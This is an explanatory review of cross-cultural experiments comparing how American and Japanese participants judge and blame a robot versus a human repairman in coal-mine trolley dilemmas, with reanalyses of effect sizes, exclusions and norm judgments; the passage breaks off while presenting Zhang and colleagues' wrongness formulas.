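# "Blaming the Reluctant Robot": how people in the United States and Japan blame robots and humans in moral dilemmas

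## What is the human-robot blame asymmetry, and why test it in Japan?

The human-robot blame asymmetry is the finding that people blame a robot more than a human for declining to intervene in a moral dilemma. Most of the early evidence came from participants in the United States, so *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) tested whether the pattern also appears in Japan. In its two experiments, a robot or a human must either let four miners die or cause the death of one. The patterns of blame were parallel in the two countries, although Japanese and American participants differed somewhat in how readily they treated a robot as a moral agent and in what they permitted it to do.

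### The dilemma in the coal mine

The experiments adapt the trolley dilemma, which comes from a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the usual version, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and someone can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Malle, Scheutz and their co-workers moved the story to a coal mine, where a robot could plausibly take the human's place. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting a rail switch and sees four miners in a train without working brakes or steering. If the train stays on its path, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the agent switches it onto a long side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will strike a single miner whose headset keeps him from hearing it. The agent either switches the train (action) or leaves it alone (inaction). Each participant in the 2021 study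 read about one agent and one decision, so nobody compared the robot with the human directly.

Komatsu and colleagues use trolley cases because they are interested in the design of robots that will face conflicts between norms. A rescue robot at a damaged nuclear plant, for example, may not have enough operating time to reach every injured worker. Somebody has to decide beforehand whom it should reach first, and every option breaks some norm. A trolley case presents participants with the same kind of conflict and lets them compare their results with earlier ones. Psychologists have often used such cases to classify people instead. They take someone who would switch the train to lean towards utilitarianism, which requires saving more lives, and someone who would not to lean towards Kant's ethics, which requires never causing a person's death. A well-known theory adds that reason drives the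 first choice and emotion the second. Komatsu and colleagues reject this use of the dilemma, citing work that disputes both the dichotomy and the evidence for it, and they take no position on the mental processes behind the answers.

### Norms before the decision, blame after it

Participants made two moral judgments. Just before the agent decided, they said whether it was morally permissible for the agent to switch the train. This is a norm judgment, a judgment of what an agent may or should do. People can make it before anything has happened because norms govern future behaviour. After learning the decision, participants made a blame judgment by rating how much blame the agent deserved for it, on a slider from no blame at all to the most blame possible.

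When people judge how much to blame an agent, they consider which norm it broke, whether it did so intentionally, whether it could have avoided breaking it, and whether its reasons justified the decision. Two people who agree about the norm can therefore disagree about how much blame the agent deserves. For example, someone may think the repairman should have switched the train but blame him very little for not doing so, because choosing who dies is a terrible thing to ask of anyone.

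People also have to assume different things about a robot to make the two judgments. To say what a robot may do, they need only assume that it can follow norms, which is a modest assumption because norms are a kind of rule. To blame it for a decision in a dilemma, they have to assume that it can weigh conflicting reasons and make a justified choice of its own. Several philosophers deny that any robot can do this, but in the earlier studies that Komatsu and colleagues review, about two thirds of participants blamed a robot without difficulty. The remaining third objected that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only runs a program whose human makers deserve the blame. The term in the 2021 study for this refusal to treat a robot as a proper target of moral judgment is moral disqualification.

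### The American evidence

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) made the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the second experiment, mean blame for the human was 60 for switching the train and 12 for not switching it. For the robot, the means were 40 and 29. Switching the train therefore raised mean blame by 48 points for the human but only 11 for the robot. This pattern is called an interaction, because the effect of one factor (action or inaction) depends on another (human or robot). If the two increases had been equal, there would have been no interaction, even if people had blamed one agent more overall.

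A year later, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz, Jodi Forlizzi and John Voiklis, added drawings of the agent to the story to find out what sort of robot people had in mind. The first of its three experiments (633 participants) reproduced the asymmetry for a robot drawn as a machine. Participants blamed a robot with a humanoid body in much the same pattern as they blamed the human, even though the text describing the two robots was identical. The second experiment (941 participants) did not replicate the asymmetry. The third (423 participants) used a new version of the dilemma, in which the agent opens a chute so that a heavy cart falls onto the tracks and slows the train. The asymmetry returned, at the edge of statistical significance, and again only for a robot that looked mechanical or was described only in text.

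| Experiment | Human, action | Human, inaction | Robot, action | Robot, inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, Experiment 1, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, Experiment 3, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, Experiment 3, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

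In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for inaction. In the follow-up, though, that gap is only about 4 to 7 points, and most of the interaction comes from people blaming the robot far less than the human for acting. Part of this may be an artefact. Between a quarter and a third of participants in those two experiments rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, and they often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average for both decisions. The 2021 study removed such participants before comparing blame. The claim about appearance is also weaker than it looks, because the first experiment's direct comparison of the mechanical and humanoid robots was not significant (p = .11).

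The case for an asymmetry specific to inaction rests on a larger body of data. Komatsu and colleagues report that Scheutz and Malle went on to run a series of studies with over 3,000 American participants, in which blame for the two agents differed only when they did not intervene. The average interaction had a Cohen's d of 0.25. Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean:

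d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 15-point gap between two groups gives a d of 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. A d of about 0.2 is small, so an interaction of 0.25 is also small, and small studies will often miss it. By a standard power calculation, an experiment needs roughly 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size, so we should expect occasional failed replications even if the effect is real.

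Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a chapter summarising this line of research, add that people impose the same norms on humans and machines and judge them differently only after learning what the agent did. Their explanation is that people find justifications for the human's decision by imagining what the human went through in making it, but cannot imagine any such experience for the machine and so grant it no such justifications.

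Scheutz and Malle, in an early draft of *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, describe a separate experiment with a contrasting result. They rewrote the coal-mine story for 199 participants so that the collision with the single miner slowed the train. His death, a side effect in the earlier story, became the means of saving the four. Participants blamed action (41.6) more than inaction (21.5), and it made no difference whether the agent was a robot or a human.

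This may be a real limit of the asymmetry, but the experiment changed more than one thing. The new text described the agent as directing the train "toward the single miner", and in the first experiment of the 2016 follow-up, that wording alone removed the asymmetry even though the death was still a side effect. The new text also put more stress on saving lives, as Scheutz and Malle point out. With 199 participants, a test would also miss an interaction of 0.25 more than half the time. Both stories in the 2021 study keep the death as a side effect, so the draft's result is not evidence against finding the asymmetry there.

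### Why Japan was the test

One earlier study had already tested for the asymmetry outside the United States and did not find it. In 2016 Komatsu gave Japanese students a translation of the coal-mine story. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that neither the type of agent nor the choice between action and inaction affected whether participants thought the agent had done wrong. The 2021 paper adds that the pattern of blame was also missing. But Komatsu's methods differed from those of the original study in several ways, and Komatsu and colleagues judged in 2021 that the two studies were hard to compare. The wrongness result in particular is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because Malle and Scheutz found no asymmetry in American participants' wrongness judgments in any of their three 2016 experiments. Those participants were reluctant to call either decision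 wrong, and the difference between robot and human appeared only in their blame ratings, which used a finer scale.

Japan was also a sensible place to look for differences. Like the United States, it has a strong commitment to robotics, so robots are a familiar idea in both countries. But the two differ in religious tradition, in how much weight they give to the individual over the group, and in public attitudes to robots. Nearly all research on moral judgments of robots had used Western and mostly English-speaking participants. A closely matched experiment could show whether the 2016 result reflected culture or method.

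### Three predictions

Komatsu and colleagues did not expect culture to affect every moral response equally, and they made a separate prediction for each.

"Blaming the Reluctant Robot" predicts less moral disqualification in Japan. It argues that whether a robot can be a moral agent depends on cultural beliefs, and many writers have claimed that Japanese people see robots as helpers similar to humans, while Americans see them as fundamentally nonhuman. The support for this contrast is fairly loose, since the paper cites a magazine essay by Joi Ito for the American fear of robots. The prediction also requires a further step from liking robots to holding them responsible, which the paper presents as a conditional.

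Their second prediction, about norms, was that Japanese participants would be more willing to let the robot intervene than to let the human intervene, while American participants would make no such distinction. This prediction builds on *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, for which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 people's answers to three trolley problems. People in Japan endorsed sacrificing one person for several much less often than people in the United States did. Awad and colleagues connect such differences to relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* describes the twelve-item questionnaire researchers use to measure it. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about the people around them, such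 as that those people have many chances to get to know others. Average scores are higher in the United States than in Japan.

Across the 23 countries with data on both, relational mobility correlated with endorsing the sacrifice in the switch version of the problem at r = 0.67 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The proposed explanation is that people are more cautious about endorsing the sacrifice where relational mobility is low, because friends who think less of them are hard to replace. Other research had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses the sacrifice and are less likely to choose them as a partner. Komatsu and colleagues reasoned that relational mobility is unlikely to apply to robots, so the Japanese reluctance to endorse the sacrifice should ease when a robot acts.

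This argument has a gap. The social penalty that Awad and colleagues describe falls on the person who voices the opinion, and a Japanese participant who approves of a robot killing one miner to save four has still voiced it. The prediction follows only if approving of the sacrifice sends a weaker signal about the speaker when a robot makes it than when a human does. The 2020 data don't show whether this is true, because those problems featured only a human agent. Awad and colleagues also warn that comparing the United States with Japan may exaggerate the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the Western countries most willing to endorse the sacrifice and Japan is among the Eastern countries least willing.

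Komatsu and colleagues had no mechanism to offer for the American half of their prediction, so they assumed by default that there would be no difference between robot and human. The original 2015 paper had reported that people expected the sacrifice more strongly of robots. But when Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed its first experiment, they found that 73.5% of participants permitted the robot to switch the train and 65.4% permitted the human to, a gap that chance could easily produce among 127 people. Later evidence also favours no difference. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) presented a version of the coal-mine case to 1,002 American adults, divided among four conditions, and found that 71.1% permitted the repairman to redirect the train and the same percentage permitted the robot to.

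"Blaming the Reluctant Robot" predicted that Japanese and American participants alike would blame the robot more than the human for inaction. Blame depends on how people reason about causes, intentions and states of mind, and studies have found this reasoning fairly stable across cultures. If the asymmetry arises because people can put themselves in the repairman's place but not the robot's, there is little reason to expect it in one country and not the other.

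However, the prediction about blame partly depends on the one about norms. If Japanese participants think that a robot, more than a human, ought to switch the train, they have a reason to blame the robot more than a human for not doing so, whether or not they can imagine the repairman's position. An asymmetry in Japan could then have a different source from the one in the United States, even if the blame ratings looked the same.

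## Do Japanese and American participants hold robots to moral norms in the same way?

Japanese and American participants largely hold robots to moral norms in the same way. Participants in both countries readily said what a robot may do in the mine, and few objected to the question. Fewer Japanese participants refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgment, and the Japanese participants more often permitted intervention by the robot than by the repairman. How much they differ from Americans in these respects depends a good deal on which American data are used for the comparison.

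### How the experiments worked

Both experiments varied the agent (human or robot) and the decision (action or inaction), giving four versions of the story. Participants read the dilemma one paragraph at a time, at their own pace, and typed a reason after each of their two judgments. They answered the permissibility question before learning the decision, so only the agent factor is relevant to the norm results.

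For the first experiment, Komatsu and colleagues had a professional translator put the English story into Japanese, and another translator, who had not seen the original, put it back into English. The researchers compared the two English texts and revised the Japanese where they differed. This method, called back-translation, catches changes in the content of a story, but it is less good at showing whether a phrase like "morally permissible" is equally strict in both languages. If the Japanese phrase is stricter, it should lower the ratings of both robot and human, so it is safer to compare the two countries on the gap between robot and human than on the overall level of the ratings.

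The researchers measured moral disqualification using participants' written reasons. A keyword program searched these for disqualifying remarks, such as that the agent is "just a robot", and two of the researchers checked the results. The measure captures only what participants chose to write, so someone who thinks it absurd to blame a robot but writes only that four lives outweigh one is not counted as disqualifying it.

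Experiment 1 used the switch case. Komatsu and colleagues recruited 548 people (mean age 46) through Yahoo! Japan's crowdsourcing service and kept 503 after removing those whose explanations were meaningless, irrelevant or missing. They compared the results with the American data from 2015 and 2016 rather than recruiting new American participants.

Experiment 2 used the chute case and ran in both countries at the same time. The agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops a load of coal onto the tracks, but a miner working behind a cart would fall through and die. Pretests had suggested that people would favour intervening less here than in the switch case. After exclusions, the sample included 786 Japanese students, who took part as coursework, and 499 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

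The Japanese participants in Experiment 2 had a mean age of 21, and the Americans 37. All of the Japanese participants were students, and 69% of those recruited were men, against 48% of the Americans. Any of these differences could produce a gap that looks cultural. Experiment 1 offers a partial check, because its Japanese participants were on average 25 years older than the students. A result that appears in both Japanese samples is unlikely to be due only to being young or at university.

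### Who refused to judge the robot

In Experiment 1, 16.3% of the Japanese participants who read about the robot disqualified it (39 of 240), compared with an average of 32.0% in the three American experiments of 2016. The difference was large (p < .001), although Komatsu and colleagues advise caution about comparing separate data sets. In Experiment 2, 18.7% did so in Japan (74 of 396) and 25.1% in the United States (77 of 307), a smaller difference that was only just significant (p = .04).

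The Japanese rate barely moved between the two experiments, so the gap shrank from 16 points to 6 mainly because the American rate was lower. The story participants read may explain the lower American rate. In the 2016 experiments, Malle and Scheutz found that 35.5% and 32.5% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame in the switch case, but only 23% did so in the chute case. The Americans of 2021 also read the chute case, and their rate was close to 23%. The rate also depends on how the story describes the machine. In his lecture slides *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, Malle reports that in a dilemma about a military strike, 27.5% of participants denied moral agency to an "AI agent" and 48.6% denied it to an autonomous drone. There is therefore no single American rate of disqualification to compare with Japan's.

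The 6-point gap in Experiment 2 is also imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 13 points. The coding was less reliable in Japanese. The program and the human coders agreed on 97% of the American cases and 92% of the Japanese ones. After correcting for chance agreement, the figures were .89 and .69, where 1 is perfect. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, but they had disagreed with the program about 8% of the Japanese cases, which is more than the 6-point gap between the countries. Japanese participants disqualified the robot less often in both experiments, as predicted, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

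In Experiment 1, participants objected more often to blaming the robot than to judging what it may do. Seventeen (7.1%) disqualified the robot when explaining their permissibility judgment, and 37 (15.4%) when explaining their blame rating. Since 39 people did so at least once, 22 must have accepted the permissibility question but objected to blaming the robot, while only two did the reverse.

Experiment 2 produced the same pattern in both countries:

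| Disqualified the robot when explaining | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| whether intervening is permissible | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| how much blame it deserves | 16.7% | 23.8% |

Explanations of blame differ significantly between the countries (p = .02), while explanations of permissibility do not differ at all. This fits the idea that blaming a robot assumes more about it than setting norms for it does. Similarly, Malle and Scheutz found in 2016 that participants rejected artificial agents about half as often when judging whether the decision was wrong as when judging blame. The researchers suggested that wrongness is more a judgment of an action and blame a judgment of an agent. Chen and Xie asked Americans only about norms and also found few objections. A language model that sorted their participants' explanations by theme classed 7.6% of those about the robot as denying that robots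 have moral agency. The share rose to 12.4% when the story mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot.

However, some of the difference may come from the questions. People naturally write about the miners when asked why switching the train is permissible, but they have to write about the robot when asked why it deserves a certain amount of blame. The blame question also always came second, after participants had more time to think about what kind of thing they were judging.

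In Experiment 2, the Japanese and American participants were equally willing to say what a robot may do, which is the most basic test of whether people hold robots to moral norms. The Americans were more reluctant than the Japanese only about holding the robot responsible.

### What the robot may do

The norm hypothesis predicted that Japanese participants would find intervening permissible more often for the robot than for the human, and that Americans would make no distinction. The table shows how many participants found intervening permissible. The last column gives the gap in percentage points, with an approximate 95% margin of error calculated from the sample sizes.

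| Sample | Case | Robot | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Experiment 1 | switch | 64.7% | 54.8% | +10 (±9) |
| United States, 2015 data | switch | 73.5% | 65.4% | +8 (±16) |
| Japan, Experiment 2 | chute | 50.6% | 39.7% | +11 (±7) |
| United States, Experiment 2 | chute | 54.8% | 56.8% | −2 (±10) |

In Experiment 1, the Japanese participants were significantly more permissive of the robot than of the human (p = .03). But the American data from Malle and colleagues tended in the same direction, and the gap between robot and human did not differ significantly between the countries (p = .92), so Komatsu and colleagues concluded that the experiment did not support the norm hypothesis. In Experiment 2 the gap did differ between the countries (interaction p = .04), which they counted as support. Overall, they concluded that the hypothesis had partial support.

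The Japanese gap was about 10 points in both experiments, although they used different stories and samples a generation apart in age. The American comparison changed from 8 points in favour of the robot to 2 points against it, but this may be noise because the 2015 sample was so small. The two American results are compatible, yet one led to a verdict of "not supported" and the other to "supported".

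The norm hypothesis therefore depends on the size of the true American gap, which most other evidence puts near zero. Komatsu and colleagues mention unpublished American replications by Scheutz and Malle in which the norms for robots and humans were indistinguishable. Malle describes the norms in the American mine studies as very similar for the two agents, both for what they may do and for what they should do. Chen and Xie found identical rates for the robot and the repairman, and they cite thirteen studies by Malle's group with similar norms for both. If the 2015 gap was mostly chance, Experiment 1 supports the norm hypothesis more strongly than the paper's discussion allows. The evidence would still be inconclusive, because comparing the Japanese gap from Experiment 1 with Chen and Xie's result gives a difference of about 10 points between the countries, which by a rough calculation is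 not statistically significant (p of about .10).

Komatsu and colleagues instead conjecture that their experiments differed because harder dilemmas bring out cultural differences in norms more clearly. The switch case was a fairly weak dilemma, since most people in both countries favoured intervening, whereas opinion on the chute case was close to evenly divided. Their explanation is plausible in general, because the agent can make less difference when most people already agree on the answer. Chen and Xie cite a similar observation to explain why they found no difference between robot and repairman.

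But the conjecture does not fit the data very well. If a harder dilemma brought out a Japanese tendency to make an exception for robots, the Japanese gap should have grown in the chute case, but it stayed about the same. To explain the results, the harder dilemma would have to remove an American preference for robot intervention that exists in the easier one, but later American studies of the switch case found no such preference. A small and noisy American sample in 2015 is a simpler explanation.

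Japanese participants were also generally less willing than Americans to permit intervention. In Experiment 2, 44.7% of them permitted it, compared with 55.7% of Americans (p < .001). Experiment 1 found a difference in the same direction (p = .06), as had the earlier survey by Awad and colleagues. In the chute case, Americans were 17 points more likely than Japanese participants to let the repairman open the chute, but only 4 points more likely to let the robot do so. The argument from relational mobility predicts this larger gap for the human. In the switch case, however, Americans were more permissive by similar amounts for both agents, 11 points for the human and 9 for the robot. Komatsu and colleagues do not report measuring relational mobility in either experiment, so even the chute result is only consistent with the proposed mechanism and does not test it.

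Before comparing norms, "Blaming the Reluctant Robot" excluded everyone who disqualified the robot, including people who had objected only to blaming it. This affects only the robot's results. If the excluded people were unusually opposed to intervention, leaving them out raised the share of participants who called the robot's intervention permissible. That cannot account for the whole Japanese gap in Experiment 2. Even if all 74 excluded participants had answered "not permissible", the robot's rate would have been 41%, still slightly above the human's. In Experiment 1, the same assumption would erase the gap. That assumption is unlikely to be true, because most of the excluded people had answered the permissibility question without complaint, but a modest bias could matter for an interaction that reached only p = .04.

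Finally, saying that a robot may intervene is weaker than saying that it should. Komatsu and colleagues write in their discussion that Japanese participants more often "called for" the robot to intervene, but they had asked only whether it was allowed to. Some people answer these two questions differently. Of the 1,002 Americans in Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 said that the agent should redirect the train although doing so was impermissible, and 43 said that it was permissible but that the agent should not do it. The Japanese participants may have meant that a robot has more licence to sacrifice one miner, without thinking that it has a stronger duty to. The robot's inaction would be a violation only if it had a duty to intervene.

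### Did beliefs about robots explain the differences?

Experiment 2 ended with questions about robots that were meant to help explain any differences between the countries. Participants who had read about the robot chose which of six pictures was closest to what they had imagined, or said that they had imagined no particular robot. All of the Japanese participants chose a picture, as did 90.3% of the Americans. The Japanese participants chose two of the more machine-like robots relatively more often than the Americans did. Participants' choice of picture was unrelated to their judgments of permissibility or blame.

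Participants also rated robots on scales from 1 to 10, and Komatsu and colleagues combined the answers into three measures. Trustworthiness covered whether participants would trust the robot, whether they would feel secure relying on it, and whether they expected robots to be helpful to society. Experience covered the capacity to feel fear, pain and joy, and agency covered memory, intelligence and self-control.

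| Mean rating (1 to 10) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 6.52 | 5.95 |
| Experience | 3.45 | 2.17 |
| Agency | 7.28 | 5.96 |

All three differences were highly significant. A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale would not explain why the Japanese participants rated agency further from the middle than the Americans did, though it could explain their higher ratings of experience, where the American average was near the bottom.

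Komatsu and colleagues were struck that the Japanese participants pictured a more machine-like robot than the Americans did, yet credited it with more feeling and trusted it more. They suggest that people in Japan have a lower threshold for considering a robot capable, so even one that looks like a machine can be seen as having sophisticated capacities. The ratings support this only in comparison with the American ones. The Japanese average for feeling, 3.45, is still well below the middle of the scale, so the typical Japanese participant doubted that robots feel anything, but less strongly than the typical American did.

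None of the differences in trust, experience or agency predicted the differences between the countries in disqualification or norms. The study therefore found no evidence that, for example, Japanese participants disqualified the robot less often because they saw more of a mind in it. For agency this is weak evidence, because answers to the three questions in that measure were only weakly consistent with one another (their internal consistency was below .50, where 1 is perfect). The measure also left out the item on whether robots can deliberate, though weighing reasons is the capacity that blaming a robot most clearly assumes. The measures of trust and experience were much more consistent, at .80 and .87, but they did not predict the differences either.

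## Did people in both countries blame the robot more for not acting?

Participants in both countries probably blamed the robot more than the human for not acting, but the 2021 study provides stronger evidence of this for Japan than for the United States. Japanese participants blamed the robot more in both experiments. Americans took part only in Experiment 2 and showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance, so the conclusion about them also relies on other studies.

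### The blame ratings

The table gives mean blame, from 0 to 100, after Komatsu and colleagues had removed the participants who disqualified the robot.

| Experiment | Decision | Robot | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Japan, switch case) | action | 36.3 | 38.3 | −2.0 |
| 1 (Japan, switch case) | inaction | 30.4 | 22.0 | +8.4 |
| 2 (both countries, chute case) | action | 42.4 | 41.2 | +1.2 |
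| 2 (both countries, chute case) | inaction | 23.7 | 14.3 | +9.4 |

In both experiments, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting, but blamed the robot 8 or 9 points more for not acting. In Experiment 1, the interaction between agent and decision narrowly missed significance (p = .06, d = 0.18), but the difference for inaction was significant (p < .05, d = 0.30). Testing inaction separately was reasonable because the earlier American studies had found a difference only there. Experiment 2, with more than twice as many participants, found a significant interaction of similar size (p = .02, d = 0.15), with a d of 0.36 for inaction.

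Participants blamed the robot less for inaction than for action in both experiments, although the paper's title might suggest that they blamed it mostly for failing to act. In the abstract of the 2016 paper, by contrast, Malle and Scheutz wrote that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. Blame for the robot was 6 points lower for inaction than for action in Experiment 1, a difference small enough for chance to explain, and almost 19 points lower in Experiment 2. The difference was larger for the human, at 16 points in Experiment 1 and 27 in Experiment 2.

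Americans assigned more blame overall than Japanese participants in Experiment 2 (means of 36.5 and 26.6), especially when the agent intervened. The difference may not be cultural, because the Japanese participants in that experiment were students. The older Japanese participants in Experiment 1 averaged about 32, although they read a different story.

### How similar were the two countries?

Komatsu and colleagues analysed both samples of Experiment 2 together to test whether the countries differed. If culture had affected the asymmetry, the interaction between agent and decision should have been larger in one country than in the other. They found no sign of this, as the difference between the countries was no larger than random variation would typically produce (F < 1).

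However, this does not show that the asymmetry is equally large in both countries. The interaction in the combined sample was about 8 points. A rough calculation from the sample sizes and the spread of the ratings suggests that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 points between the interactions in Japan and the United States. If the asymmetry had been absent in one country, the test would probably have missed the difference.

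The separate results for inaction are more informative. The difference between robot and human had a d of 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where it was not significant by itself. Komatsu and colleagues do not give margins of error for these figures, but a standard formula gives approximate ones:

standard error of d ≈ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who judged the robot's inaction and the human's. After exclusions, 322 Japanese participants had read about the robot and 390 about the human. If half of each group read about inaction, n₁ is 161 and n₂ is 195, and the standard error is about 0.11. The American groups had 230 and 192 participants, and halving them the same way gives a standard error of about 0.14. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

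| Difference for inaction | d | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.42 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| United States | 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.51 |

The American interval includes both zero and the Japanese estimate. The same method gives an interval of −0.16 to 0.52 for the gap between the countries, so the Japanese asymmetry could be a little smaller than the American one or up to about half a standard deviation larger. The American figures are also less certain than the Japanese ones, because 307 of the 499 Americans read about the robot and only 192 about the human. If those groups were also split unevenly between action and inaction, the American interval would be wider.

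### The case for an American asymmetry

Komatsu and colleagues partly attribute the weak American result to low statistical power, since the American sample was 40% smaller than the Japanese one. Low power can be only part of the reason, because a sample of this size would have detected an effect as large as the Japanese estimate more than 80% of the time.

"Blaming the Reluctant Robot" also revisits earlier American data on the chute case. The 2016 experiment gave a d of 0.43 for inaction, and an unpublished study by Malle with 266 participants gave 0.42. Both are close to the Japanese figure, so the American result of 2021 may be low by chance. But the 2016 paper reported raw gaps of only about 4 to 7 points in the chute case, and with a typical standard deviation of 30 points, a d of 0.43 would mean a gap of about 13. The recalculation presumably left out participants who had disqualified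 the robot. If so, the size of the effect depends heavily on whether those participants are included.

Komatsu and colleagues' best evidence comes from participants who had said intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent had not intervened. Among them, the robot received just under 17 points more blame than the human in both countries (d = 0.58 in Japan and 0.51 in the United States). These groups are small, but even a rough confidence interval for the American effect size, about 0.1 to 0.9, excludes zero.

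Komatsu and colleagues focus on the participants who said that the agent may intervene, because these participants "perceive inaction as a norm violation". The participants had not said that the agent should intervene, but 94% of the Americans in Chen and Xie's experiment who permitted intervention also thought that the agent should intervene.

This result also suggests that the Japanese asymmetry does not come only from Japanese participants' greater willingness to let the robot intervene. The 17-point gap is between people who gave the same answer about permissibility, so that difference in norms cannot explain it directly. It also could not explain much of the roughly 10-point gap in the full Japanese sample. Even if people who permitted intervention blamed the robot's inaction 30 points more than everyone else did, the 11-point difference in permissibility would add only about 3 points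 to the robot's average.

The comparison is imperfect because participants said whether intervention was permissible after learning whether the agent was a robot or a human. Those who permitted the robot to intervene may therefore differ in other ways from those who permitted the human to.

Komatsu and colleagues also argue that the similarity in blame between the two countries is more than a failure to find a difference, because the same experiments found cultural differences in disqualification, norms and beliefs about robots. Those findings show that their methods could detect some differences, but a difference in overall rates is much easier to detect than a difference in the size of an interaction, and the one cultural difference in how people treated robot and human norms was only just significant. The consistency of the Japanese results is more convincing, since the asymmetry appeared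 both in the older sample and among the students, who read different stories.

A later paper, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2025), adds to the evidence for the asymmetry. It covers thirteen studies and, according to Chen and Xie, found that people blame humans less than robots for choosing inaction. Komatsu is a co-author, and some of the thirteen studies may overlap with those already described here, so they are not necessarily all new evidence.

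### What happens if nobody is left out?

Random assignment makes the people who judge the robot comparable to the people who judge the human. Removing those who disqualify the robot makes the two groups less comparable, because nobody disqualifies a human. The people who remain in the robot group may be more inclined to blame anyone, which would make people seem to blame the robot more than they really do.

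A worst-case calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. Komatsu and colleagues removed 151 of the 703 people who had read about the robot in Experiment 2, or 21.5%. Suppose that all of them had set the slider to zero, and that the same share had read about each decision. The robot's mean for inaction would then be:

23.7 × (1 − 0.215) ≈ 18.6

This is still about 4 points above the human's 14.3, a gap that would be just large enough to be significant. The assumption is harsh but not absurd, because people in the 2016 experiments who rejected artificial agents as targets of blame often chose zero. In the United States, the gap was smaller and the exclusion rate higher, so the same assumption would probably remove most of the difference.

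The same assumption lowers the robot's mean for action from 42.4 to about 33.3, which is 8 points below the human's. The interaction would grow from about 8 points to 12, but most of it would come from people blaming the robot less for acting, as it did in the 2016 data. The asymmetry is therefore specific to inaction among the roughly four in five participants who accept that a robot can deserve blame, but it may not be among the public as a whole.

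### Are people more lenient towards the human?

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people blame the human less, rather than because they blame the robot more. People understand why a repairman would hold back in such a terrible situation, so they reduce his blame. They may not understand a robot's restraint in the same way, so they don't reduce its blame. Scheutz and Malle give much the same explanation in their chapter. Chen and Xie call this leniency toward the human empathic mitigation and cite several studies for it, including *AI in the Sky* (2019), in which Malle, Magar and Scheutz made the comparison in a dilemma about a lethal military strike.

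The results for people who thought intervention was permissible fit this explanation well. An excuse only helps someone who has done something wrong, so people should soften their blame mainly when they think the repairman ought to have acted. About half of the sample thought intervention was permissible, and they showed a gap of 17 points, compared with 9 in the full sample. The people who thought it was impermissible must therefore have shown little or no gap.

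An early experiment also suggests that this leniency towards humans depends on the comparison people have in mind. In the draft of their chapter, Scheutz and Malle asked each participant to judge both the human and the robot in the version of the mine story where the single miner's death is the means of stopping the train. When participants judged the human first, 14% thought his inaction was morally wrong. When they had already judged the robot's inaction, 35% thought so. Scheutz and Malle speculate that, after considering a robot, some people see letting fate take its course as passive machine behaviour and expect a human to do better. The groups were small, and the question was about wrongness rather than blame.

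The action ratings are harder to explain. A repairman who switches the train faces the same awful choice as one who doesn't. If people blamed the human repairman less than the robot for not acting because they imagined his predicament, they should also have blamed him less for acting, but they blamed the two about equally for that. The explanation works only if people find it easier to sympathise with someone who can't bring himself to kill than with someone who can.

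Chen and Xie's experiment offers some support for this narrower idea. When participants explained their answers, the main theme for 14.2% of those who judged the repairman and 7.2% of those who judged the robot was that switching the train is active killing, while leaving it alone only allows deaths to happen. One participant wrote that a repairman who does not intervene "cannot be held responsible for the 4 miners dying". People seem to use this defence more often when the agent is human. However, Chen and Xie treat the analysis as exploratory, and their participants were explaining what the agent may or should do, before it had made any decision.

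People may also blame the robot more because they think it has a stronger duty to act, but the 2021 study did not measure this. In Chen and Xie's sample, 78.7% said that the robot should redirect the train and 73.1% said that the repairman should. The difference was not significant (p = .14), but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. If people do expect more of robots, some of the extra blame could come from that expectation rather than from sympathy for the human.

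### Does it matter how capable people think the robot is?

A rival explanation is that people judge a machine differently because they think it has less agency, the ability to plan and act. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested this in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, with 625 participants in the United Kingdom. Everyone read about an agent called Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, described as having high or low agency and high or low experience (the ability to feel). Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's behaviour was in nine situations, such as digging through a grave she hadn't noticed or giving female employees smaller pay rises.

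Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1, combine into a judgment of wrongness (W):

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine with low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I
- Machine with high agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

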